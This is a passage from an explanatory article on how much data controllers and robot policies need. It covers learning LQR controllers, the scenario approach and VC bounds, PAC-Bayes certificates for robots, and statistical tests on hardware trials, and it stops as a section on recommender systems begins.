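Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, studied the case where A and B are unknown. Their method, Coarse-ID control, has three steps:

1. Start the machine from rest N times, feed it random inputs for T steps, and find the A and B that best predict each next state. Each run is called a rollout.
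2. Calculate how far the estimates could be from the true matrices.
3. Look for the controller with the lowest guaranteed cost across all systems within those error limits.

The third step is normally a hard search. Dean and colleagues rewrite it so that most of it becomes a convex problem. In such a problem, any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable, and a computer cannot get stuck at a solution that is better only than those near it. The method returns no controller if the limits are too wide for it to find one that works throughout them.

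The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ and for large enough N, the controller's cost exceeds the best possible cost by a fraction of at most

C × √((n + p) × ln(1/δ) ÷ N)

Halving the excess cost therefore takes four times as many rollouts. The number of rollouts grows in proportion to n + p, which is about as slowly as possible, because there are n(n + p) unknown numbers and each measurement supplies n numbers.

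C depends on the machine. It is larger if disturbances persist for a long time under the best controller, and smaller if the inputs and noise move the machine strongly in every direction. Dean and colleagues point out that these effects oppose each other. An unstable machine is hard to control but easy to estimate because it responds strongly to the test inputs, and the reverse is true of a heavily damped machine.

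### Sixty rollouts or 48 million

The main experiment simulated a system with three state variables and three inputs. Without control, its deviations grow by up to 2.4% per step. Each rollout lasted six steps, and the researchers repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

With 60 rollouts, controllers designed as if the estimates were exact stabilised the system in only about 80 of the 100 repeats, and there was no warning when they failed. The robust method found stabilising controllers from few rollouts and returned no controller when the uncertainty was too great. However, its controllers often performed worse than the non-robust ones that did stabilise the system.

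Dean and colleagues don't calculate how many rollouts their theorem requires for this system, but their constants give about 48 million at δ = 0.05. With that many, the theorem guarantees a stable system and a cost at most twice the optimum. The source of this number can be traced because the true A and B are known here.

| Calculation | Rollouts required |
|---|---|
| As published: stable, and at most twice the optimal cost | 48 million |
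| Stability only | 11 million |
| Stability only, with a firmer controller in the proof | 150,000 |
| The same, with error limits calculated from the observed states | about 450 |

The proof shows that a robust controller exists by checking that the best controller for the true system can tolerate the estimation errors. In this example, large inputs are penalised heavily, so the best controller removes only 3% to 4% of a deviation per step, and small errors could destabilise the system. The same argument works for any stabilising controller, so the third row instead uses one that cancels the whole deviation at once, which tolerates much larger errors.

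The last row replaces the paper's general error bound with a tighter one, also proved in the paper, that uses the states actually observed. This removes a factor of 16, which is squared to 256 in the sample count. The figure of 450 assumes that the observed states are about as varied as expected. Even this calculation uses only the last step of each six-step rollout, as the proofs do, while the experiment used all six. Most of the gap between 48 million and 60 therefore comes from how the proof is constructed, and very little from a need to cover harder systems. However, an engineer couldn't produce this table before collecting data, because every row uses the true matrices.

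In the experiments, Dean and colleagues replaced the proved error limits with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by simulation. They used the fitted model to generate 2,000 artificial datasets, fitted a new model to each, and measured its distance from the original model. They used the 95th percentile of these distances as the error limit. This limit was typically about twice the true error, whereas the proved limits would have been orders of magnitude larger than the true error.

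The bootstrap is a safer shortcut than setting β = 2 in SafeOpt, at least on these examples, because its estimates were usually too cautious. But it lacks the proved guarantee, and Dean and colleagues recommend the proved limits for mission-critical systems. They also found that the controllers performed nearly ten times better when the third step minimised the cost for the estimated model and required only stability for the others, though they had no end-to-end theorem for that version.

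All of this concerns the finished controller. The method does not limit how far the machine may stray while random inputs are being used to collect data.

### Systems that need exponentially more data

The simulated system was easy in one respect, because each state variable had its own input. In many machines, the inputs reach some variables only through others. For a class of such systems, Tsiamis and Pappas (2021), in *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, proved that estimating A to within ε can take at least

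4ⁿ⁻³ ÷ (3ε²) × ln(1/δ)

samples, whatever the algorithm. Each additional state variable quadruples the number. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 1.6 million samples for 10 variables and 1.7 trillion for 20.

But an engineer may not need an accurate estimate of every number in A. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) therefore asked how much data it takes just to stabilise a system. Their hard example is a chain of variables with an input at one end. Each variable passes a fraction μ of its value to the next, and the variable at the far end is the one that needs stabilising. Two versions of the system differ only in whether the final link pushes that variable up or down. No single controller stabilises both, so the learner has to find out which version it has. With 10 variables and μ = 0.5, 1/512 of the input reaches the final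 link, and noise hides most of its effect.

The amount of data depends on the controllability index, κ, which is the number of steps an input needs to influence every state variable. If the inputs have an average power of 1, the hardest systems need at least

½ × (1/μ)²ᵏ⁻² × ((1 − μ)/μ)² × ln(1/(3δ))

samples, where k in the exponent stands for κ. For μ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Controllability index | Minimum samples in the worst case |
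|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 243 |
| 10 | 249,000 |
| 20 | 261 billion |

Inputs ten times as large would cut these numbers a hundredfold, if the machine could withstand them.

Tsiamis and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the data needed, which is at most exponential in κ if no link is too weak. With a short chain, the data needed therefore grows only moderately with the number of variables. In Dean and colleagues' example, κ is 1.

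Simulations by Tsiamis and Pappas showed the same pattern. They estimated a chain from data, first with an input only at the end, then with a second input halfway along, and finally with an input at every other variable. The number of samples needed appeared to grow exponentially with the chain's length in the first two cases, but much more slowly in the third, where κ is 2. When each variable kept its full value from one step to the next, so that the effects of the inputs accumulated, growth looked moderate for chains of up to nine variables, so length alone didn't make a chain hard to estimate.

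How hard a real plant is to learn depends on how many links separate the inputs from the most distant variable, how weak those links are, and whether natural disturbances move the variables in between. A robot arm with a motor at every joint should be near the easy end, because torque changes a joint's speed and speed changes its position. A row of ten rooms with a heater only in the first is closer to the hard case.

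*On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) describes systems that can be easy to estimate, because noise affects every variable, but still need exponentially more data to stabilise as they grow. Some of these systems produce nearly identical data but have no stabilising controller in common. Chains that accumulate their inputs can also lead to high regret during learning, because a small test input may grow into a large deviation further along. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that this regret can grow exponentially with κ.

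### Starting without a stabilising controller

Many LQR algorithms need a stabilising controller to start. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2025) removes this requirement for a learner that observes only costs and never estimates A or B.

The algorithm learns rules in reverse order, starting with a good rule for the last step of a short run. It then keeps that rule fixed, adds a step before it, and learns a rule for the new first step. Each run ends after a few steps, so its cost stays finite even if the initial controller is unstable. The last rule learned becomes the controller for continuous use.

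If ε is the accepted error in K, the number of runs grows at most as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues also found a mistake in the analysis of an earlier algorithm of this type. The corrected bound can grow as an arbitrarily high power of 1/ε, depending on the machine.

They tested the new rate in simulation, with 300 repeats at each accuracy. On a system with one state variable, the number of runs grew as (1/ε)^0.67, so a tenfold improvement in accuracy took about 5 times as many runs, compared with 100 times under the bound. On a system with two variables, the exponent was 1.55, or about 35 times as many runs. The bound held for both systems, but an engineer who used 1/ε² to extrapolate from a pilot would have collected too much data, by a much larger factor on the first system.

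The simulations don't test the bound's constants, which still depend on the machine, and they include no safety limits. Starting with a stabilising controller gives some protection during learning, and an algorithm that doesn't need one doesn't replace that protection.

### Designing for randomly sampled conditions

Sometimes the engineer has a good model but doesn't know the conditions of use. Her robot's load, tyre wear and floor friction may vary from day to day. She could draw N combinations of these at random and choose the controller that minimises her objective while meeting the specification for all of them. She then needs to know how large N must be for the controller to fail on at most a fraction ε of new combinations. The allowed probability of an unlucky draw, usually called β in this field, corresponds to δ. Simulated samples take only computing time, but measured samples require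 real operation.

The first general answers used the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of designs is. It is the largest number of sampled conditions for which designs in the family can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues (2013), in *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities*, credit Vidyasagar (2001) with showing that VC theory was useful for control and with turning its error bounds into sample counts. They also mention a learning method for finite sets of designs that Koltchinskii and colleagues published in 2000.

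One of the better VC results says that if

N ≥ (5/ε) × (ln(4/β) + D × ln(40/ε))

where D is the VC dimension, then every design that passes all N samples has a failure rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − β.

The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in the mid-2000s, applies to convex problems and needs far fewer samples. In 2008, Campi and Garatti found the exact count for a class of these problems. For a controller with d adjustable parameters, it is the smallest N for which

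Σ (N choose i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0 to d − 1

The left-hand side is the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent trials when each trial fails with probability ε. A simpler formula, (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + d), always gives a large enough N. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses it for controllers that repeatedly plan a few steps ahead, where each sample is a possible sequence of disturbances.

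Suppose the controller has 10 parameters, the engineer accepts a failure rate of 1%, and β is one in a million.

| Method | Samples |
|---|---|
| Testing one finished design, with no failures | 1,375 |
| Scenario approach, exact binomial count | 3,260 |
| Scenario approach, simple formula | 4,764 |
| VC bound, if the VC dimension is 10 | about 49,000 |
| VC bound, for a specification written as a 10 × 10 matrix inequality | about 844,000 |

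The simple formula gives a sample count 46% higher than the exact one. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) derives a sharper formula that gives 3,610 samples, only 11% more than the exact count.

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because many control specifications take the form of matrix inequalities. Chamanbaz and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of such a problem is at most 2d × log₂(4en²), where n is the size of the matrix and e is about 2.718. The bound is about 202 for the example. They say algorithms that apply such bounds directly may be "of limited use in practice".

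The larger VC counts cover every design that passes the samples, even one the engineer picked by intuition, whereas the scenario count covers only the optimal design for the sampled conditions.

### Why convexity made the count accurate

A one-parameter problem shows how the scenario approach works. Suppose an engineer must set a safety distance, and each sampled condition gives a braking distance. The shortest safety distance that covers all the samples is the longest braking distance among them. That sample alone determines the design, so removing any other would not change it.

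The design fails on one more condition, drawn in the same way, only if that condition has the longest braking distance of all N + 1. Each condition is equally likely to have the longest, so the average chance of failure is 1/(N + 1), whatever the distribution of braking distances (ignoring ties).

In a convex problem with d parameters, at most d samples determine the optimal design. *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs with Structured Dependence* (2015) calls the maximum number of such samples Helly's dimension and notes that it never exceeds the number of decision variables. By the same reasoning, the average failure rate with N samples is at most d/(N + 1), or 0.31% for 10 parameters and 3,260 samples. The engineer's limit of 1% is about three times as high because it must hold for all but one in a million sets of samples, not just on average.

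When exactly d samples always determine the design, the failure rate follows the same probability distribution in every such problem with d parameters. The worst-case bound therefore gives the number of samples the engineer needs, which is rare among the bounds compared so far. In other convex problems, fewer than d samples may determine the design, and the bound then overestimates the number needed.

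Convexity also lets the engineer select 10 parameters with only 2.4 times as many samples as it takes to test a single finished design.

The guarantee still has conditions. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) lists the standard ones, including that a solution must exist for any set of samples and that it must be unique. A load too heavy for any controller would violate the first condition. The samples must also be independent and represent real use. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) stresses that the method needs no mathematical model of the uncertainty, which is an advantage if the samples are measurements. If the engineer draws loads from a range that she guessed, the 1% applies to loads drawn that way and not necessarily to the loads in real use.

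### What neural controllers lose

A neural network's output is not a convex function of its weights, so the number of weights no longer limits how many samples determine the result. Removing any one of thousands of samples might change the controller that training produces. Even if the simple scenario formula applied, a network with 10,000 weights would need 2 million samples. The VC bound applies without convexity, but it would require about 41 million samples if the VC dimension equaled the number of weights.

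Some conventional designs have the same difficulty. The robot-joint example of Chamanbaz and colleagues uses a controller that receives only some of the state variables, which makes the problem non-convex. *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints* (2020) cites a scenario theory that Campi, Garatti and Ramponi later developed for non-convex problems. The theory's guarantee depends on how many samples turned out to determine the design, so it is known only after the design is finished.

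Alamo and colleagues describe another option, algorithms that propose a controller, test it on fresh samples, and propose another if it fails. The test set grows slightly at each attempt, because more attempts give a bad controller more chances to pass by luck. If attempt k receives a share of β proportional to 1/k², the tenth attempt needs about 1,900 samples without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. This number is the same for a neural network as for a controller with 10 parameters.

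Using a neural controller therefore reduces the engineer's ability to plan the design more than her ability to check the result. For the convex problem, she knows in advance that 3,260 samples are very likely to be enough to produce a controller that meets the target. With a neural network, she can test each attempt but doesn't know how many attempts or training samples she will need. Since even a good controller can fail a strict test by bad luck, Alamo and colleagues allow failures on a few test samples but require a larger test set.

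## Robot policies with certificates, checked by trials

Testing a neural controller on fresh samples uses up data that could have improved it. PAC-Bayes theory lets an engineer train and certify a controller on the same samples, and it doesn't require the problem to be convex. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2020) applied it to robots that steer or grasp using depth sensors. Each sample is an environment, meaning everything outside the robot that affects a run, such as a layout of obstacles or an object to pick up. The policy has to work in a new environment on the first attempt.

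The method uses data to calculate a certificate, an upper bound on the policy's average loss that holds with a stated confidence. The researchers then ran the certified policies in new environments, so their results show how far each certificate was from the average loss measured there.

### A penalty for moving away from the prior

PAC-Bayes theory certifies a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. In each new environment, the robot draws a policy at random from the distribution and follows it. The engineer finds the distribution in three steps:

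1. Before looking at the training environments, choose a prior, P₀. This is a distribution that favours policies she expects to work.
2. Draw N training environments independently from the conditions of use, and find the cost of candidate policies in each. Costs run from 0 to 1, where 1 might mean a collision.
3. Choose a new distribution, P, called the posterior, that makes the right-hand side of the following bound as small as possible.

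With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training environments,

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) ÷ (2N))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P has moved from P₀. It is zero if the two are the same.

This penalty replaces the union bound over all policies. With 50 candidate controllers, a union bound adds ln 50, or 3.9, to the numerator regardless of the data. If the prior weights all 50 equally, a posterior that puts all its weight on one controller also has a divergence of ln 50, so PAC-Bayes offers no advantage. But if the posterior spreads its weight evenly over the best 25, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.7.

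The difference matters most for neural networks. Their weights vary continuously, so there are infinitely many policies and a plain union bound gives no finite bound on failure. The divergence can still be small if the prior was already reasonable, because it depends less on the size of the network than on how far training moved the weights from the prior. If the prior and posterior are both bell-shaped with the same spread, moving one weight by s standard deviations adds s²/2 to the divergence. Moving 10,000 weights by a tenth of a standard deviation each adds 50, which gives a penalty of about 12 percentage points with 2,000 environments and δ = 0.01. Moving them all by a full standard deviation adds 5,000, and the bound becomes vacuous.

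Majumdar and colleagues use this formula for training but calculate the final certificate from a tighter version. With 100 environments, no failures and a posterior equal to the prior, the formula limits the failure rate to 19.5%, and the tighter version limits it to 7.3%. The tighter version improves on the formula because it accounts for the small variance of rare events, which is also why the exact binomial bound improves on Hoeffding's inequality.

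The guarantee applies to the average over policies drawn from P, so it doesn't cover a single policy that the engineer picks. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that safety-critical uses may call for a single fixed policy, and leave that case to future work.

### Guaranteed and measured success

In the main simulation, a wheeled robot drives at 2.5 metres per second for five seconds among 20 to 40 cylinders. It measures the distance to obstacles along 20 rays and steers away from nearby ones. In the grasping task, a neural network uses a depth image of an object to select where to grip it. The researchers measured success in 100,000 new obstacle courses and on 1,000 new objects. Every certificate in the table holds with 99% confidence.

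| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance, 50 preset controllers | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| The same | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| The same | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Obstacle avoidance, 10 adjustable parameters | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping, neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Drone, 100 preset controllers | 1,000 (simulated) | 88.6% | 18 of 20 flights |

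In the simulated tasks, the guaranteed maximum failure rate is 1.2 to 3 times the measured rate. That is unusually close for a worst-case bound in reinforcement learning, and close enough for an engineer to use.

The bound is less accurate as a forecast of how much training data the task needs. The guarantee for the 50 preset controllers passes 90% between 1,000 and 10,000 environments, but the policy trained on 100 succeeded 91.3% of the time. Training on 10,000 environments instead of 100 strengthened the certificate but barely changed the robot's performance. Much of the extra data is unavoidable, because a certificate close to the true rate always requires a lot of it. Even for a finished policy that fails 8.7% of the time, it would take about 2,900 test environments to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

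N also counts environments, not runs, and the method needs results for many policies in each environment. For the version with 10 adjustable parameters, the final calculation used 30,000 sampled policies in each of 100 environments, or 3 million simulated runs. For grasping, the researchers first tried 750 grips on each of the 2,000 objects to create a training signal, then evaluated 1,000 sampled policies per object. Those 3.5 million grasps would take a real arm more than a year at ten seconds each. The certificate therefore needs relatively few environments but depends on a simulator that can run each one thousands of times.

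The penalty also seems to have helped the policy itself. The network trained with it grasped 82.0% of the new objects, while a network with the same design trained without it grasped 78.0%.

### What 18 successful flights can confirm

The drone, a 75-gram Parrot Swing, flew for five seconds at about 2 metres per second among cylinders in a netted area. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, or 90%, compared with a guarantee of 88.6%. Twenty flights are too few to test that guarantee closely. The exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 68.3% to 98.8%, and a drone with a true success rate of only 75% would do at least this well about 9% of the time.

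The flights are therefore consistent with the certificate, but no result from 20 flights could have confirmed it. For 20 successes out of 20, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives a lower limit of 83.2%, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval. A one-sided limit would be 86.1%, still below the guaranteed 88.6%. Confirming the guarantee with one-sided 95% confidence would take 25 flights without a failure, or about 1,400 flights if the drone kept succeeding in 90% of them.

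The flights tested the step from simulation to hardware, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the certified policy had crashed in half of its flights, the simulator would clearly have been wrong. But the test left out a common source of error, the obstacle sensor. The drone didn't have one, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

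### Larger obstacles than in training

The theorem assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments. Majumdar and colleagues also derive a certificate that allows for a limited difference between the two distributions, again measured by the KL divergence. They tested it by training the robot among mostly small obstacles and then enlarging them. The average obstacle radius rose by 0.11 metres, or 41% of the robot's radius, which amounts to a divergence of 0.0819.

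| Training environments | Ordinary certificate: failures at most | Measured failures, original obstacles | Certificate allowing for the shift: failures at most | Measured failures, larger obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10.7% | 5.7% | 27.6% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% | 5.4% | 23.8% | 8.0% |
| 5,000 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 19.7% | 8.2% |
| 10,000 | 6.6% | 5.6% | 18.5% | 8.0% |

(The last column is for the policy trained to allow for the shift.)

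With 5,000 or more environments, the ordinary certificate's upper bound on the failure rate is lower than the robot's actual failure rate among the larger obstacles. The table doesn't give the ordinary policy's failure rate there, but policies trained on the larger obstacles also failed about 8% of the time, so the ordinary policy is unlikely to have stayed within the certified 7%. More data made this problem worse because it tightened the bound for conditions that no longer held.

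The certificate that allows for the shift held, with a bound more than twice the measured failure rate. More data would hardly tighten it. Even if the engineer knew that the true failure rate in the original conditions was 5.6%, the formula would still give a bound of about 17% after the shift, because it has to cover the most harmful change of that size, and the enlarged obstacles were a milder one. She would also have to know the size of the shift in advance. The researchers could calculate it, as 0.0819, because they had written both distributions.

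For some disturbances, an engineer can state a physical limit instead. In *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021) point out that a change in the wind invalidates the certificate of a drone trained in one wind profile. Their planner chooses from a library of short manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, they calculate a funnel, a region the drone cannot leave as long as the disturbance stays below a stated strength. Training counts a run as a failure if any part of a funnel touches an obstacle, even if the drone would have missed it. The certificate then holds for any wind up to the limit, but the obstacle courses must still come from the training distribution.

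### Demonstrations and synthetic objects as priors

A better prior leaves less for training to change, so the penalty is smaller. Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, built their priors from human demonstrations. A person controlled a simulated robot for an hour to an hour and a half per task, and a neural network learned to imitate the recordings. The network also takes 5 or 10 random numbers as input, and different numbers produce different styles of movement, such as gripping a mug at different points on its rim. The researchers then froze the network's weights and used new environments to adjust only the distribution of these numbers. This made a large difference for mugs, where success in simulation rose from 83.3% to 98.4%.

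They transferred the policies for two of the tasks to a real arm without further training.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Navigating indoors | 1,000 | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |

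In the easy pushing task, the real arm fell short of the guaranteed 88.8% success rate in two of three sets of 15 pushes, with 12 and 13 successes. Ren and colleagues suspect imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms. Chance could also explain the shortfall, since an arm that succeeds exactly 88.8% of the time gets 12 or fewer out of 15 in almost a quarter of sets. All 45 pushes together give an interval of 73% to 95% for the success rate, which neither confirms nor contradicts the guarantee.

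The certificate and the real-arm trials may also measure different things. The pushing task used a graded loss based on how far the box ended up from the target, while the results on the real arm appear to be counts of successes. A limit on the average loss doesn't limit the number of failures, because the average can be small even when many trials are near misses.

The mug result is stronger. If the 75 grasps were independent, the 74 successes would confirm a rate above 93.0% with 95% confidence. But the grasps involved only 25 mugs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, explains that evidence for a claim about unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of attempts. The training data has the same problem. The researchers divided 50 mug designs among demonstrations, training and testing, then made more mugs by stretching and shrinking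 them, so the 500 training environments came from fewer than 50 designs. Strictly, the theorem covers only new sizes and positions of those designs. The results on the separate test designs suggest that the policy works more widely, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, built a prior from synthetic objects instead. For mugs, they trained policies on random hollow cylinders, then used the same 500 mugs as Ren and colleagues to decide how much weight to give each policy. This raised the guaranteed success rate from 93.0% to 94.6%. The real arm tried to grasp 10 mugs three times each and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. They say this validates the bound, but the 95% interval for the real arm's success rate starts at 83%, below the guarantee.

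In Agarwal and colleagues' drone simulations, more training data again tightened the guarantee without much change in the true cost. Going from 980 to 4,480 training environments lowered the guaranteed upper limit on average cost from 20.9% to 16.8%, while the true cost stayed at about 13.8%. The 16.8% limit doesn't guarantee that the drone will get through at least 83% of new obstacle courses, as Agarwal and colleagues interpret it, because they define cost as the share of a course's 12 manoeuvres that the drone fails to complete. A drone that crashed after the tenth manoeuvre on every course would have an average cost of 16.7%, so it would meet the guarantee without finishing any course.

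### Certificates for actor-critic learners

Most deep reinforcement learning for robots uses actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts the reward that will follow. Two recent papers provide certificates for these methods, but neither certificate bounds a failure rate.

In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walking and running robots for up to 300,000 steps, froze each policy, and recorded 100 evaluation episodes. They used these recordings to fit new networks that predict the discounted return. The certificate is an upper limit on the average squared error of these predictions.

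Dividing the recordings into six portions tightened the certificates. The predictor fitted to one portion serves as the prior for the next, which leaves less to learn at each step. On a simulated humanoid, the resulting certificates were about as tight as those from simpler methods with twice the data. In another 100 episodes, the certificates and the actual errors had a correlation above 0.9 for better-trained policies on almost all the robots.

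Tasdighi and colleagues present the certificates as a way to quantify the risk of malfunction, but a small prediction error doesn't mean that the robot is safe. For example, a robot that falls over at the first step of every episode has a very predictable return. The certificate could help an engineer decide whether to trust a forecast of the robot's performance, but she would still need to check separately that the forecast performance is acceptable.

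The theory behind these certificates also assumes independent samples, but consecutive states in an episode depend on each other. Tasdighi and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only some of the recorded states. Robot data generally has this problem. Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* that each movement limits where a robot can be next, and that wear, changing loads and terrain add further dependence.

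Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, include the dependence in the bound. Their algorithm, PB-SAC, certifies a lower limit on the average discounted return of policies drawn from the posterior. For long episodes, the limit is the estimated return minus

√(R² × τ × (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) ÷ (T × (1 − γ²)))

where R is the largest reward per step, T the number of recorded episodes and γ the discount factor. The new term is τ, the mixing time, which is roughly how many steps it takes for the robot's starting state to stop mattering.

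Suppose R = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and the divergence is 10. The highest possible return is then 100, and the certificate is 2.6 points below the estimate if τ is 10 steps and 26 points below if τ is 1,000 steps. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning required data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for this γ, while the new one requires data in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100.

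The weak point is the mixing time, which nobody knows for a real robot. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the rewards in an episode become unrelated to earlier ones, and keep the largest estimate so far. Too high an estimate only loosens the certificate, but too low an estimate makes it stronger than the data support. In simulations of four walking and running robots, the certified return rose as the policies improved, and PB-SAC performed about as well as the standard algorithm it extends.

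Zitouni and colleagues' certificate helps detect a policy that did well in training by luck. They state that their notion of safety is not avoiding obstacles. Like any bound on average reward, the certificate allows rare, serious accidents unless the reward penalises them heavily, which would loosen the bound.

### Exact and sequential tests on hardware

Once the policy is fixed, an engineer doesn't need a prior, a simulator or a mixing time. She can run the robot, count the failures and use the exact binomial calculation. The usual version is a little too cautious because the number of successes has to be a whole number. Vincent and colleagues correct this by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count, which makes the confidence level exact and the bound as tight as possible. However, two testers with identical results can then report different bounds. For one policy that succeeded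 in 38 of 50 trials (76%), *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 64.1% on the success rate, with 95% confidence.

Vincent and colleagues also show how to choose the number of trials before running any. For each possible true success rate, they calculate how far below it the bound will fall on average, and they take the largest of these shortfalls. An engineer can then choose the smallest number of trials that keeps this largest shortfall acceptable.

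Comparing two policies takes more trials, because both results are uncertain. *Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy, at 5% significance and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics researchers typically run far fewer, from 10 to 60 per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after every trial.

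A test designed for a fixed number of trials is not valid if experimenters add more because the results are unclear, which is tempting when there are so few. If they check a test at the 5% level at ten evenly spaced points and stop as soon as it shows a difference, the chance of finding a difference when none exists is about 19%.

Snyder and colleagues designed a test, called STEP, that lets the tester check the results as the trials proceed. The tester sets the acceptable chance of a false result and the maximum number of trials in advance. After each pair of trials, one per policy, the tester uses a rule to decide whether to stop and declare a winner or to continue. The rule keeps the total chance of a false result, over all the checks, within the limit for every possible pair of equally good policies. This worst-case guarantee requires few extra trials because the only unknowns are the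 two policies' success rates. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. If the policies are nearly equal, it may reach the maximum without a decision.

Testers can reduce the number of trials further by recording how far the robot got instead of only whether it succeeded. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to these graded scores. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, graded scores cut the number of hardware trials by about 45%, and in one example they established a difference in 18 trials instead of 80. For safety, the engineer has to check that the score measures the right thing, because a robot that carries a box most of the way before hitting someone may get a high score for progress.

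Comparing many policies brings back the union bound. With 10 policies there are 45 pairs, and each comparison may use only a small share of the total risk, which reduces statistical power. *AnyRank* (2026) recovers some of that power by passing unused risk from one comparison to others. It also warns that robotics papers often rely on large-sample approximations when their samples are too small.

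All these tests assume independent trials, which are harder to get when robots work longer without a reset. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial tasks, starts each job in the state the previous one left, so a misplaced part can cause several failures in a row. The paper therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or accounting for the dependence between jobs. If the warehouse robot moves 100 boxes in each of five shifts, the engineer may have closer to 5 independent results than 500.

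### Conformal prediction

The engineer may want a limit that the next run will probably stay within, rather than a failure rate. For example, she may need to know how wide to make the clear zone on either side of the robot's planned path. Conformal prediction gives such a limit without a model of the robot.

She runs the finished policy n times and records the largest distance by which the robot left its path in each run. To get a limit that the next run will respect with probability at least 1 − α, she sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest, where

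k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

As with the braking distances in the scenario approach, if conditions stay the same, the next run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the lowest k is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. For 95%, 19 runs are enough, and the limit is the largest of the 19 distances. With 18 runs, k is still 19, which is more than the number of runs, so the data give no limit.

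This seems to need much less data than the 59 failure-free runs in the exact binomial table, but the guarantee is weaker. The 95% is an average over the sets of 19 runs that the engineer might have recorded. For the set she has, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that fewer than 95% of future runs will stay within the limit. To reduce that chance to 5%, she needs to use the largest distance from 59 runs, the same number as in the binomial table.

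Researchers have used conformal prediction to help robots avoid collisions and plan from instructions in ordinary language, with a specified probability of success. Vincent and colleagues object that conformal prediction gives no information about how bad the remaining cases are. A robot that strays 10 centimetres in most runs and 10 metres in one run out of 50 can have the same 95% limit as one that never strays more than 10 centimetres. Their method bounds the whole distribution of scores, so it also gives some information about the worst runs.

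### Short training times on real robots

Some robots have learned useful skills on hardware quickly. Tasdighi and colleagues cite a legged robot that learned to walk outdoors in 20 minutes. The remote-controlled race car improved on its starting policy within 75 practice episodes.

Training times like these show how little data a particular robot needed once it had a suitable starting point. The race car started with a safe policy and earlier driving data. The arm that grasped mugs needed no training on hardware, but it relied on 300 demonstrations, 500 simulated mugs and a simulator that matched the real arm well. An engineer who plans for the same training time without the starting policy, the demonstrations or the simulator should expect to need more.

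They also don't measure the error of any bound. Nobody calculated a worst-case sample size for the walking robot, and the SAH³/ε² formula can't give one for continuous movement. Dividing the joint angles and speeds more finely would increase the formula's prediction without limit, but wouldn't change the 20 minutes the robot took to learn to walk.

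## Recommender systems: evidence from logged and live traffic

Websites collect data much faster than robots do. On 1 May 2009, Yahoo logged about 4.7 million visits in which its front page featured an article chosen at random. Recommender systems use records like these to learn which article, advertisement or product to show each visitor.

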